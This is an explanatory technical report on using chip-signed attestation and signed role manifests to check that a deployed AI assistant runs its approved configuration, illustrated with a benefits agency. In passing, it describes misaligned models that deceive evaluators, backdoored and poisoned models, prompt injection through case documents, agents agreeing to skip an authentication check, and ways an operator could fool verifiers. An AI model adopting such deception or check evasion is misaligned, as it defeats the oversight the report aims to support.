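# Which adversaries a hardware-rooted role signal for AI systems defends against

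## What a role signal claims, and the three adversaries

A hardware-rooted role signal is a statement, signed with a key held inside a computer chip, that a running AI system has the configuration someone approved for its job. The configuration consists of the model, its instructions, the tools it can call and any program that checks its actions. "Role signal" is a working term, because engineers have no settled name for the idea, though several recent papers describe parts of it. An organisation that lets an AI system into its records would like to know that the system is the approved one, doing the approved work, without relying on the word of whoever runs the server.

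An authorised role is the set of tasks, data, tools and limits that an accountable party has approved for an AI system. Suppose a benefits agency gives its caseworkers an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant may read case files and answer questions about them, such as whether a household has reported new income since March. It may not change files or export them (move the files or their contents out of the agency's case system). The head of the benefits programme approved these terms and is accountable for them. The agency's IT department runs the assistant on servers it rents from a cloud company. A signed file, the role manifest, lists the approved configuration: one particular model, one system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any question), a search tool with read-only access, and a monitor that checks each request the model makes to that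 tool.

Software alone can do a good part of this. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for AI agents that work across several organisations, compares an agent's model, the code of its tools and a fingerprint of its system prompt with values approved at set-up, and refuses to run the agent if any of them differ. The design exists as a simulation. Its checks are unsigned because, according to the paper, a signature adds nothing when "no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement". At the benefits agency, whoever runs the server is such a party.

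*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a case in which an operator under a regulatory duty declares that an audited model handles the live traffic, and someone then swaps the model or disables a safety filter. The agent's action records are still well formed and correctly signed, because the software that writes them still holds the key, but they describe a system that is no longer running. The paper proposes using evidence from a layer beneath anything the operator can rewrite. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) raises the same problem with identity credentials, since an agent can present valid ones while running a compromised model.

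### Hashes, signatures and enclaves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute from a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It establishes which key signed the message, but not whether the message is true.

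A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor's memory and execution that the host machine's own administrator should be unable to read or alter. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines it by three properties: unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use, alter that data, or alter the running code. These parties can include the host's operating system, its administrators and the owner of the infrastructure, all of whom ordinarily have full access. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the processor fetches encrypted data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to that workload, operates on it in isolation, and encrypts the result before writing it back. The consortium aims only to make attacks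 by the machine's owner no longer "economically or logically viable", and disclaims absolute security.

Trust in a hardware-rooted role signal starts with a root of trust. NIST's *Hardware root of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines this as "an inherently trusted combination of hardware and firmware that maintains the integrity of information". In an enclave, the root of trust is the processor's signing key and the circuits and firmware that use it. "Inherently trusted" means that no lower layer checks the root of trust.

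When software loads into an enclave, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. In attestation, the hardware signs the measurements so that a remote party can check them. The signed message is called a quote. The verifier compares the quote with reference values, which are the measurements it expects for the approved configuration, and the relying party acts on the result. At the benefits agency, the relying party could be the case database, which would open files to the assistant only after the verifier reports a match.

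### Three adversaries

The three adversaries differ in what they control at the start. Their motives matter less to a technical defence, because a stolen password works for anyone who has it.

A misaligned model pursues aims outside its authorised role and may hide this from its overseers. It controls its own outputs and whatever its tools reach. In the benefits agency, it controls every word of the answers that caseworkers read and the search requests sent to the case database, which is much less than an administrator controls. The model does not choose its own system prompt, cannot see the chip's keys, and cannot physically tamper with the hardware.

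The operator is whoever deploys and administers the system, including insiders with administrative rights. An operator controls the configuration, the host software and the network, and often the building that houses the machines. This adversary could be an ordinary employee of the agency. For example, an IT manager under pressure to find savings could quietly set the assistant to score claimants for fraud, a use the head of the programme never approved, or add a tool that copies files to a contractor.

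An outside attacker begins with none of these things. It has no legitimate rights over the system and tries to alter, steer or copy it. The attacker might be a criminal group that wants the case files, or a claimant who hides instructions in a letter, hoping the assistant will follow them instead of its system prompt. Security researchers call the claimant's method prompt injection, and it requires only a document that the assistant will read, not a break-in.

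People who build enclaves have drawn up their own lists of adversaries, which show how specialists categorise them. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) is a draft framework for repeated attestation, published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Its companion threat model, MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), names six adversaries, and ANSSI's paper names four. Neither list has been tested much. MITRE states that its working group carried out no formal threat assessment, and its *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* page invited comments on the draft until August 31, 2026.

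| Adversary | Controls at the start | Nearest entries in MITRE | Nearest entries in ANSSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned model | Its outputs, and whatever its tools reach | None | None |
| Operator | Configuration, host software, network, often the building | System operator; malicious tenant insider | Malicious admin; physical attacker |
| Outside attacker | Nothing | External actor; neighbour on the same physical host; attacker on industrial control systems | Tenant on a shared host |

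The first row has empty cells partly because enclaves exist to protect a customer's program from the machine around it. The lists therefore describe threats to the program, and an AI model is part of the program. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that sorting threats by type of attacker, as these lists do, systematically misclassifies a model whose training left it with the wrong goals, because there is no attacker. The survey calls this an "agentic insider threat", a model that passes safety evaluations, does useful work, and departs from its instructions only in conditions that the evaluations did not cover. It adds that no evaluation before deployment can detect such a model, but this follows from the definition and doesn't show how many real models fit it.

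"Operator" can also refer to two different parties. In a rented data centre, one company, the host, runs the physical machine, and a customer, the tenant, decides what runs on it. Confidential computing mainly protects the tenant from the host. MITRE also lists a tenant's rogue employee as a threat, and its framework lets the operating-system vendor's reference values override the tenant's, so that such an employee cannot authorise a doctored kernel (the core of the operating system). For business logic and application settings, though, the framework generally treats the tenant's policy as the source of truth. The benefits agency is the tenant, and its IT department, which writes those settings, is also the operator whom the head of the programme might have reason to doubt.

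MITRE also excludes physical attacks, reasoning that the cloud company's guards and locks deal with them. ANSSI lists a physical attacker but notes that the hardware vendors exclude this attacker from their security targets. The exclusion matters a good deal for an operator who owns the building.

Two adversaries on the published lists are missing from the table. MITRE includes a verification service that has been compromised or coerced into issuing passing results for the wrong machine. ANSSI includes the chip manufacturer and anyone in its supply chain who can copy the keys. Everyone else in the scheme assumes these parties are honest, so they belong with the conditions below.

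Real cases mix these types of adversary. ANSSI observes that a tenant who escapes its sandbox, the restricted space in which its software runs, may gain administrator privileges. A misaligned model might gain them too, by finding a flaw in its sandbox or talking an employee out of a password. It would then have an operator's controls, so any defence against it would have to work against an operator. An insider paid by an outside group is also an operator for technical purposes. MITRE puts rogue employees and intruders with privileged access in the same category, presumably for the same reason.

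The harder mixture is an outsider who tampers with the model before anyone deploys it. *AI Integrity*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes attacks that embed malicious behaviour in a model so that it serves the attacker. They range from backdoors, which a trigger phrase activates, to "secret loyalties" that need no trigger. Its example of a backdoor is from 2025, when a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the DeepSeek R1 model and gave users a way around its safeguards. In such a case, the attacker has no contact with the benefits agency. The agency deploys a model that already serves the attacker, and at run time it faces a misaligned model, except that a person chose the model's aim.

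### When a valid signature supports the claim

The checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure* are unsigned, but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives a worked example for a public body that wants signed ones. The relying party checks that the quote's signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the measurement matches a reference the relying party trusts, and that the quote contains a random number the relying party supplied, which rules out a replay of an old quote. If all three checks pass, the paper concludes, there is evidence that the system "was launched with the approved software state in a genuine TEE" (a trusted execution environment).

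The head of the benefits programme wants to know something larger, that the assistant is acting in its role. Five further things have to be true before the quote supports that. The list is original analysis and no standard's checklist:

1. Only genuine hardware holds the signing key.
2. The measurement covers everything that shapes the system's behaviour.
3. The reference values describe the role that the accountable party actually authorised.
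4. Every consequential action passes through the measured system.
5. A system with that configuration stays within its role.

All of them are needed to infer the assistant's conduct from a number on a screen. If any one of them fails, the inference fails too, even though the signature still verifies.

Possession of the key comes first because everything else depends on it. Someone who copies the key out of a chip can sign the approved measurements on any machine, running any software, and the verifier will see a valid quote. ANSSI notes that keys have leaked. MITRE lists trustworthy silicon among its assumptions and concedes that its framework cannot detect forged measurements if that assumption is false.

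A measurement may not cover everything that affects what a system can do. According to ANSSI, the host can add pages of memory to an enclave after start-up, and the measurement does not include them. The usual answer is to start with a small piece of carefully reviewed code that checks each later piece before running it. For AI systems, Spina and colleagues propose hashing the files that hold system prompts and filter rules. Model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, which they consider too much to hash at every start, so they would verify the weights during decryption. They also warn that ordinary measurement may miss code that a program fetches while it runs. *Agent Trust Infrastructure* covers the model, tools and prompt, but leaves out the host and the program binaries, and it checks only once, when a request first arrives. Changes outside the machine can also go unmeasured. Suppose the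 assistant's search tool logs in to the case database with a read-only account, and an administrator then gives that account write access. The tool can now alter case files, although its code and hash have not changed.

A verifier needs to know who wrote the reference values, because a hash doesn't show what it stands for. If the reference value comes from the IT department, a match shows only that the department is running what it says it should run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a version of this problem that involves secrecy. A verifier needs to know what code the hash stands for, but an agent with proprietary code can prove that the code ran correctly without proving that it deserves trust. For the benefits agency, the problem is more mundane. Someone has to turn "may not export files" into a list of tools and settings, and the head of the programme, or someone who answers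 to her, has to approve that list.

Work can also bypass the measured system. The IT department could run an approved assistant for the auditors while a nightly script, using an old database password, sends the files elsewhere, and everything in the quote would still be true. A similar problem occurs on the network, where a relying party needs to know that its connection ends inside the enclave that produced the quote. Spina and colleagues explain that many common load balancers (machines that spread traffic across servers) end the encrypted connection themselves and open a new one behind them, which breaks the link between connection and quote. They estimate that this affects most real deployments.

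The last condition concerns conduct, where the hardware helps least. Attestation identifies the configuration, but the belief that it behaves well has to come from testing, experience, or watching what it does. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a model's outputs can shift without any change to the code, and they place prompt injection outside the scope of infrastructure attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* discusses having a language model audit the secret code, with the hardware tying the audit to the code's hash. This may work for readable programs, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can yet infer a goal from them with confidence.

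Another response is to attest the actions as well. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system for AI agents on supercomputers. AEGIS tests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job, and checks for suspicious patterns across agents that share a cluster. It is the closest published work to a role signal in the full sense. It requires someone to write the job down as constraints that a program can test. This is simple enough for "may not change a file", but harder for "may not export", because the assistant's permitted answers are meant to contain material from the files, and a caseworker can paste an answer into an email.

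## How a chip proves which software and model were loaded

The verifier's report to the benefits agency's case database is the last of a series of steps that starts when someone switches the server on. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues provide a shared vocabulary for these steps in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document cited as RFC 9334. It names the parties and the messages that pass between them, but leaves the format of the messages to other documents.

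A machine that makes claims about itself is called the attester. Its claims are called evidence, and a quote is one form of evidence. The verifier's answer is called an attestation result.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The rented server that runs the assistant |
| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly | The chip manufacturers |
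| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Whoever builds the approved software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A verification service |
| Verifier owner | Writes the rules that the verifier applies | Someone outside the IT department |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The case database |
| Relying party owner | Decides what a passing result permits | Someone who answers to the head of the programme |

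RFC 9334 lets one organisation hold several of these roles, but the agency should be careful which ones it combines. The IT department should not write the reference values, and it should not own the verifier either, because a verifier's rule can accept any measurement on a list, and the verifier's owner could quietly add a measurement to that list.

RFC 9334 describes two ways the result can reach the database. In the passport model, the server gets a signed result from the verifier and presents it to the database. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the database, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model lets the server store a result and reuse it, which saves work, but the database may then act on an old result.

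### From power-on to a signed quote

A computer starts in layers. Code in read-only memory starts a bootloader, the bootloader starts the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts the applications. In a measured boot, each layer hashes the next one before running it. A doctored bootloader can record a false hash for the kernel, but it can't hide its own hash, because the read-only code recorded that hash before the bootloader ran. The read-only code is part of the root of trust, for which the verifier relies on the manufacturer's endorsement.

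The hashes go into registers that software can add to but not overwrite. On an ordinary server these registers belong to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that is often a separate chip. The specification, TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), from an industry consortium called the Trusted Computing Group, defines the update as follows:

`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)`

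PCR stands for platform configuration register, H is a hash function, and || joins the old value and the digest end to end. The digest is the hash of the component about to run. Suppose a register starts at zero and the machine loads a bootloader with digest d1, then a kernel with digest d2. The register then holds H(H(0 || d1) || d2). Loading a different kernel, or the same two components in the opposite order, would give a different value.

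Someone who has loaded a bad kernel can't then return the register to the approved value. They would have to find a further digest that produces that value, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern hash function. Arthur and Challener call the update one-way for this reason in *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of a guide to the TPM. Restarting the machine clears the register, but measurement then begins again with the first software to load.

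Because a register holds one value for a whole sequence of digests, the machine usually also sends an event log that lists each digest in order. The verifier repeats the calculation using the log. If the result matches the register, the log accurately lists what the boot software recorded.

The verifier requests a quote by sending a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the chip signs together with the register values. The company enclaive, which sells confidential-computing software, lists what the verifier then checks in a quote from an Intel processor: the nonce, the measurements, the chain of certificates leading back to Intel, whether any certificates have been revoked, and whether the platform's security patches are current.

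The certificate chain connects a signature to a physical product. The manufacturer certifies that a particular public key matches a private key inside genuine hardware, as Intel does for its server platforms. The verifier also needs recent lists of revoked certificates and outdated firmware, which Intel sets to expire 30 days after download. A verifier using stored copies could therefore keep accepting a platform for weeks after Intel revoked its certificate. Revocation also cannot stop forged quotes until Intel learns that someone has copied a key.

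A valid chain also covers many machines that aren't the agency's. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same factory. The agency has the same problem, since an operator could relay a quote from an approved machine while the work runs on another. Intel's evidence can include an identifier for the physical platform, which the verifier can compare with a list of the machines the agency rents.

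The relying party carries out the last step. Under RFC 9334, it assumes the attester is not compliant until it receives a passing result. The simplest policy then grants full access. A more careful policy might let an assistant running genuine but outdated software answer general questions about benefit rules while denying it access to the case files.

### TPMs, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

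Three kinds of hardware can supply the evidence for an AI system, and they protect different things.

| Hardware | What the evidence covers | Does it shield running software from the host's administrator? |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | Whatever the boot software records in the registers | No |
| Confidential virtual machine (Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP) | The virtual machine's initial contents, and what its software records later if the platform has registers for it | Yes, on the CPU |
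| Attested GPU | The GPU's hardware state, firmware and driver | Yes, on the GPU |

A TPM stores and signs measurements, but other software has to take them and send it each digest. The TPM also does not isolate the programs the machine later runs. An administrator could boot the approved software, let the TPM produce a valid quote, and then read or change the assistant's memory with ordinary tools.

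A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, so several customers can share one physical server. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) turn a virtual machine into an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP does the same on AMD processors, and AMD certifies the signing key. TDX evidence includes measurements of the virtual machine's initial contents and of Intel's own TDX software, along with four registers that programs can extend while the machine runs. It also has 64 bytes of free space where software can place a nonce, a public key or a hash.

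These fields appear in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA for a common format of attestation results. One field is a flag for debug mode, which lets the host read the virtual machine's private memory. A verifier that checked only the hashes could approve a virtual machine with debug mode on.

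TDX produces a quote in two stages. The processor first writes a report, protected by a kind of checksum that outsiders can't verify. A small Intel program on the same host, the quoting enclave, then converts the report into a signed quote that anyone can verify, according to enclaive's *Attestation Report*.

Large models do most of their arithmetic on processors called GPUs. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes this as extending the trust boundary beyond the CPU. According to Alibaba Cloud, which rents out such machines, the GPU's driver runs inside the CPU's enclave and agrees on encryption keys with the GPU at start-up. After that, only encrypted data crosses the connection between the CPU and the GPU.

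The GPU has its own attestation. A developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes a process in which the driver asks a processor on the GPU for signed measurements, and the verifier compares the driver and start-up firmware measurements with reference values. The developer was asking what the driver measurements include.

NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* describes a cloud service for checking NVIDIA's own product, in which the company runs the verifier, the store of reference values and the revocation service. In Intel's design for a TDX machine with an NVIDIA GPU, Intel's verifier checks the CPU and NVIDIA's checks the GPU. The two verifiers are independent, but neither would catch the other's mistake because they check different parts.

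A passing result for the CPU and another for the GPU don't show that the two belong to the same system. An operator might pair a valid quote from one machine with a valid GPU report from another. RFC 9334 addresses this kind of case with composite devices, in which a lead attester gathers evidence from the other components and reports how they fit together. The RFC's example is a large network router with many slots.

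Kostal and colleagues apply the idea to virtual machines and GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their combined result includes a field showing whether all the components are provably bound to each other, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". The field is optional, so a relying party has to require "true". They expect the relying party to release secrets only if every component passes. Another draft, *Composite Platform Attestation* (2026), has the lead attester sign a single message containing hashes of each device's evidence, so that the verifier can detect changes even when an untrusted party delivers the evidence.

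Both drafts are unfinished, and multi-GPU systems remain difficult to handle. The May 2026 version of the Azure draft assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, but very large models commonly need several linked GPUs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, also excludes the security of those links from its scope.

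The guide describes two ways of sending data to a GPU that has its own enclave. In the first, weights and user data stay encrypted until they are inside the GPU, so the software on the CPU only forwards them and needs no protection. In the second, an enclave on the CPU decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the GPU. The benefits assistant would need enclaves on both the CPU and the GPU, because the programs that add its system prompt and call its search tool run on the CPU.

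### Getting the model into the measurement

None of this hardware measures a model by default. Weights are a data file loaded after the machine boots, and a boot measurement may stop at the operating system or the application's code. Two servers could then produce the same measurements even if one has the approved model and the other has a doctored copy. Measuring the model takes extra engineering, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* says that not all deployments do it.

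Leaving the model unmeasured is understandable. A published specification defines how manufacturers record firmware in a TPM's registers, but someone at the deployment has to write the step that records the model. Hashing the weights slows every start, as Spina and colleagues pointed out. Each new version of the model also needs a new reference value. Many cloud customers only want to keep the host out of their data, and they already know which model they installed.

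In the direct method, a loader program hashes the weights and extends a register with the result before passing the weights to the GPU. The loader must already be part of the measured software, because otherwise an operator could substitute one that records the approved hash but opens a different file. An indirect method writes the approved model's hash into the loader, which refuses any file that doesn't match, so the loader's measurement also covers the model.

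Anton Sokolov, a researcher at the Tyche Institute in Estonia, tested the direct method on a small scale in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, using a software emulation of a TPM on a single workstation. A simulated boot extended registers 0 to 3, and register 3 received a digest that stood in for the model. He then made up a record of an AI agent's action, hashed its outcome with a fresh nonce, and included the hash in the data that the emulated TPM signed, which tied the outcome to the state of the registers. A simple checking program served as the verifier, and Sokolov ran it on four cases.

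The program returned "attested" when the registers held the expected digests and the nonce was fresh. Sokolov then put a different digest in register 3, as if someone had swapped the model. The signature still verified, but the registers no longer matched the reference, so the program returned "contested". When he replayed the first run's quote against a new nonce, the program returned "expired". Finally, he presented a forged outcome alongside the first run's quote. The check failed, and the program rejected the outcome without giving a verdict on the platform.

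The contested case matters most to the benefits agency because it repeats the problem that prompted the paper, where the model has been swapped but the action record is still valid.

Sokolov acknowledges that his test was limited. It used a software TPM, so it involved no hardware root of trust. He never hashed a real model file, and the agent's record was synthetic. The verifier did not check a manufacturer's certificates, and his mapping from the three verdicts to the draft standards for attestation results is provisional. He also tested each verdict only once. For example, the test of "expired" covered a replayed quote but not a lapsed certificate.

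The four results are also predictable from the properties of hashes and signatures, and they mainly show that existing tools can carry out the protocol from end to end. The experiment did not include an adversary who controlled the measuring software. Such an adversary could have extended register 3 with the approved digest while running another model, and the program would have returned "attested". A real deployment has to prevent this with a measured loader, which the experiment replaced with a stand-in digest.

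### Releasing a key only to the approved system

A failed check has no effect if nobody acts on it. The usual remedy is to encrypt something the system needs and release the key only after attestation succeeds. RFC 9334 lists protecting machine-learning models among its use cases, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes this arrangement for AI services.

The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key-release service, along with a policy listing the approved measurements. When the confidential virtual machine starts, it creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key, or its hash, in the free space of its quote. The service sends a nonce and checks the CPU and GPU evidence against the policy. If the evidence passes, the service encrypts the weights' key with that public key, so only the virtual machine that produced the quote can decrypt it. A server with an altered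 loader fails the check and can't decrypt the weights.

This arrangement can also show which model is running. If the encryption detects tampering, as modern schemes do, the released key decrypts only the file that the owner encrypted. The loader still has to refuse unencrypted files.

Key release protects only what the key unlocks. If the agency encrypted only the weights, the IT department could still run another model outside the measured system and connect it to the database with an old password. It would make more sense for the agency to protect the database credentials this way, so that a substitute assistant could run but could not read the files.

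The arrangement also shifts a good deal of power to whoever runs the key-release service. In NVIDIA's division of duties, the model's owner defines the approved workload, the customer decides what data may enter and what the system logs, and a separate authority holds the reference values and operates the release policy. According to NVIDIA, this arrangement remains exposed to a malicious software image from the model's provider, flaws in the code that runs the model, an application that logs users' data, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like), and physical attack. The host can also switch the machine off.

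### What changes after loading

A quote describes what the machine loaded, but a running assistant soon accumulates state that the quote doesn't cover. RFC 9334 notes that an attester's state may change immediately after it produces evidence. A nonce is of limited help because it shows that the signature is recent, not that the measurements are. If the assistant starts on Monday and the database requests a quote on Thursday, the quote will have a Thursday signature on Monday's measurements.

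Between quotes, an attacker who exploits a bug in the running program can change its behaviour in memory without any new file being hashed. Someone might also attach another GPU. Kostal and colleagues require the platform to block such changes, since their combined result holds only for the moment when the machine collected the evidence. Requesting quotes more often reveals changes sooner, but only those that leave a trace in the measurements. RFC 9334 also mentions a hardware watchdog, a protected timer that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh results showing that the system is healthy. The restart removes anything that existed only in memory.

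Repeated checks protect much less against attacks through the material a language model reads. The benefits assistant works from the conversation so far, any notes it keeps between sessions, and the case documents its search tool returns. On Wednesday, it may open a claimant's letter containing hidden instructions. Because the letter is data, it doesn't change the hashes of the model, the loader or the system prompt, and Thursday's quote still matches the reference values.

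The assistant could hash every document it reads and extend a register with each hash. A verifier with the log could then identify which documents the assistant had read, but it would have no reference values to compare them with. A reference value has to exist in advance, and nobody can publish one for a document that hasn't been written yet.

Sokolov's method of signing an outcome together with the register values shows a later auditor that a particular answer was paired with a particular platform state, but it does not let the auditor reproduce the answer. Language models usually generate words partly at random, and GPUs can round the same sum differently from one run to the next. Sokolov notes that repeating an output exactly would also require recording the state of the random-number generator and keeping the numerical software unchanged.

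### Services that offer attestation to customers

Customers can already rent much of this hardware by the hour. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic named confidential-computing products from the three largest American clouds: AWS Nitro Enclaves, Google's Confidential Space and Azure's confidential virtual machines. The combined format for CPUs and GPUs on Azure is still changing, and Kostal and colleagues issued a new draft in July 2026. Alibaba Cloud offers a software kit that lets a customer's program request a signed report on the GPU and compare it with reference measurements.

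Phala, a cloud built around confidential computing, goes further by storing a hash of the customer's application settings in the last of the four runtime registers. That hash covers the model only if the settings identify a specific weights file. Phala's documentation also lists the TDX fields customers should check for the operating system, Intel's firmware and the patch level.

With all of these services, the customer rents a machine and brings the software. Someone who uses a finished chat service instead depends on the vendor to pass on the quote and publish enough about its software for the user to interpret the reference values.

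In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the wider market in September 2026, using evidence from four vendors to rate twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use. Fifteen had a commercial technical basis in production. The ratings were largely his own judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Ansari finds that the mechanisms' commercial readiness holds only where the deployer cooperates. The deployers he worries about include one who subverts attestation or lies about which model is running. He rates none of the twenty adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

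## How a role is written into what the hardware measures

The benefits agency could run two assistants on one downloaded model. One answers caseworkers' questions about claims, and the other drafts decisions for the payments team and can suspend a household's benefit. The hash of the weights would be the same for both, but they would differ in their instructions, their tools, the credentials those tools use, and the limits on them.

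Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, treat the model and the agent as separate things to identify. The model is the trained weights and architecture. The agent is one deployment of it, with its own system prompt, tools and credentials, all of which can change while the weights stay the same. Better evidence about the model is therefore not enough to identify the agent. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) makes a similar objection to BAID, a system that proves cryptographically that a language model's whole computation ran correctly: the proof can't reveal a change in the agent's tools. The paper promotes a rival design, but the objection is sound because the tools sit outside the computation that the proof covers.

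*Who Governs the Machine?* therefore argues that a relying party needs attested permissions as well as attested code, so that it can check which tools an agent can call, which classes of data the agent can read and what constraints apply to it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise defines attestation to cover an agent's permissions and guardrails along with its model version. In a role signal, the role manifest holds this information.

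### The benefits assistant's manifest

A manifest needs an entry for everything that could turn the approved assistant into a different one. No standard settles the list. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes that existing frameworks for tracking where software came from do not yet cover models, prompt templates or tool descriptions. An illustrative manifest for the benefits assistant, with shortened hashes, might look like this:

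```
role:           caseworker-assistant
version:        7
valid:          1 October 2026 to 31 December 2026
purpose:        help caseworkers answer questions about claims
model:          weights 9f3a, tokenizer 41c8, adapters none
system prompt:  7be2
tool:           search_cases, code c05d, description 18aa
                service: case database search
                account: assistant-ro (read only)
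limits:         50 results per request, 400 per hour
                no other tools or network connections
monitor:        program e671, rules 5d90
approved by:    head of the benefits programme
```

The tokenizer is the program that turns text into the numbers a model works on. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the main file, so a manifest that listed only the main file would not cover it. The tool's description needs its own hash because it affects whether and how the model uses the tool. The manifest names the database account but leaves out the password, since auditors and others will read the manifest.

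The head of the programme signs the manifest with a key that the IT department does not hold. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes signed licences for the computing that agents may use, and treats whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority. It suggests giving the key to a regulator, an escrow agent, or a group of representatives, a minimum number of whom must sign together. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the agency signs its manifest when it adopts the policy and publishes the manifest in a transparency log, a public record that accepts additions but no changes, so nobody can later claim that a different configuration was approved.

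The measured loader that hashes the weights can also connect this file to the hardware. The loader contains the head's public key, so an operator can't substitute a different key without changing the loader's measurement. At start-up, the loader checks her signature, compares the weights, prompt, tool and monitor with their entries in the manifest, and stops if any differs. Otherwise, it extends a runtime register with the hash of the manifest.

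The quote includes the register, and the verifier compares the register's value with the one it calculates from the file the head signed. The free space in a TDX quote could carry the hash instead, but software fills that space afresh for each quote, so a compromised program that had loaded the wrong manifest could write the approved hash there. It could not undo the measurement already in the register.

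The chip and the head have now each signed the same hash. The chip's signature covers what the machine loaded, and the head's covers what she approved.

### Which changes the check catches

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The IT department edits the system prompt but not the manifest | The loader finds a mismatch and stops |
| The IT department edits both | The head's signature fails, and the hash no longer matches the reference value |
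| Someone attaches an adapter to the approved model | The loader refuses it, because the manifest allows none |
| Someone adds a blank line to the manifest | The hash changes, although the role has not |
| The database administrator gives the account write access | No change |
| The database starts including bank details in search results | No change |
| The fraud team uses the assistant to choose people to investigate | No change |

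The blank line is a nuisance with a standard remedy, which is to put the file into a fixed layout before hashing it.

The database changes are more serious, because the assistant's hardware cannot measure settings on another computer. The agency could have the database sign a statement of the account's current permissions, or have the loader try to change a dummy record at start-up and stop if the change succeeds. The result of the loader's test would be out of date as soon as an administrator changed the setting again.

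### The same file, but the right one?

A match shows that the server loaded the file the head signed. It doesn't show that the file forbids what she meant to forbid.

Suppose she wanted to prevent bulk copying, and her staff wrote this as a limit of 50 results per request. A script could send a thousand requests overnight and collect 50,000 results without breaking the rule. The hourly limit in version 7 helps, but 400 results an hour is 9,600 a day, so a script could still go through 60,000 case files in under a week, and every quote during that week would match.

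Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, accepts the same limitation in his own design, which guarantees that a system enforces the stated policy but relies on the organisation to state the right one. *Who Governs the Machine?* adds that tools which are harmless separately may be harmful together. A tool that reads case files and a tool that sends letters might each pass review, but an assistant with both can send case files out by post. Whoever approves the manifest therefore has to consider all the listed tools together.

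Where a limit sits in the configuration also matters. *Who Governs the Machine?* cites an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two AI agents had a policy of authenticating each other. In one run, they agreed to skip the check in one direction. A hash of their instructions would still have shown that the policy was present. Similarly, if the benefits assistant's ban on exports appeared only in its system prompt, the quote would establish only that the model had received the ban. Removing the tools and connections the model would need to break the ban is a much stronger safeguard.

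### Attesting properties instead of files

Researchers were already dissatisfied with exact hashes in 2004. A hash changes with every patch, even a harmless one, and the verifier learns which program is running but not how it behaves.

Vivek Haldar, Deepak Chandra and Michael Franz proposed semantic remote attestation that year. The hardware attests to a trusted virtual machine, of the kind that runs Java programs, which then inspects the program it is running and reports on its behaviour. This works because ordinary code has a structure that another program can analyse. The agency could use the scheme to confirm, for example, that the search tool's code contains no instruction to write to the database, but could not use it on the model's weights.

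Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed property-based attestation, also in 2004. The verifier checks whether a machine's configuration has some property, and a trusted authority decides which configurations qualify. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The machine supplies a signed measurement, the authority supplies the reference values that correspond to the property, and the verifier checks whether the measurement is among them. An independent auditor could certify versions 7, 8 and 9 of the benefits manifest as "cannot write to case files", and the case database would need to check only for that property.

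This is convenient, but the hardware still measures a hash. The auditor supplies the hash's meaning, and a certificate issued after a careless inspection looks the same as one issued after a thorough one.

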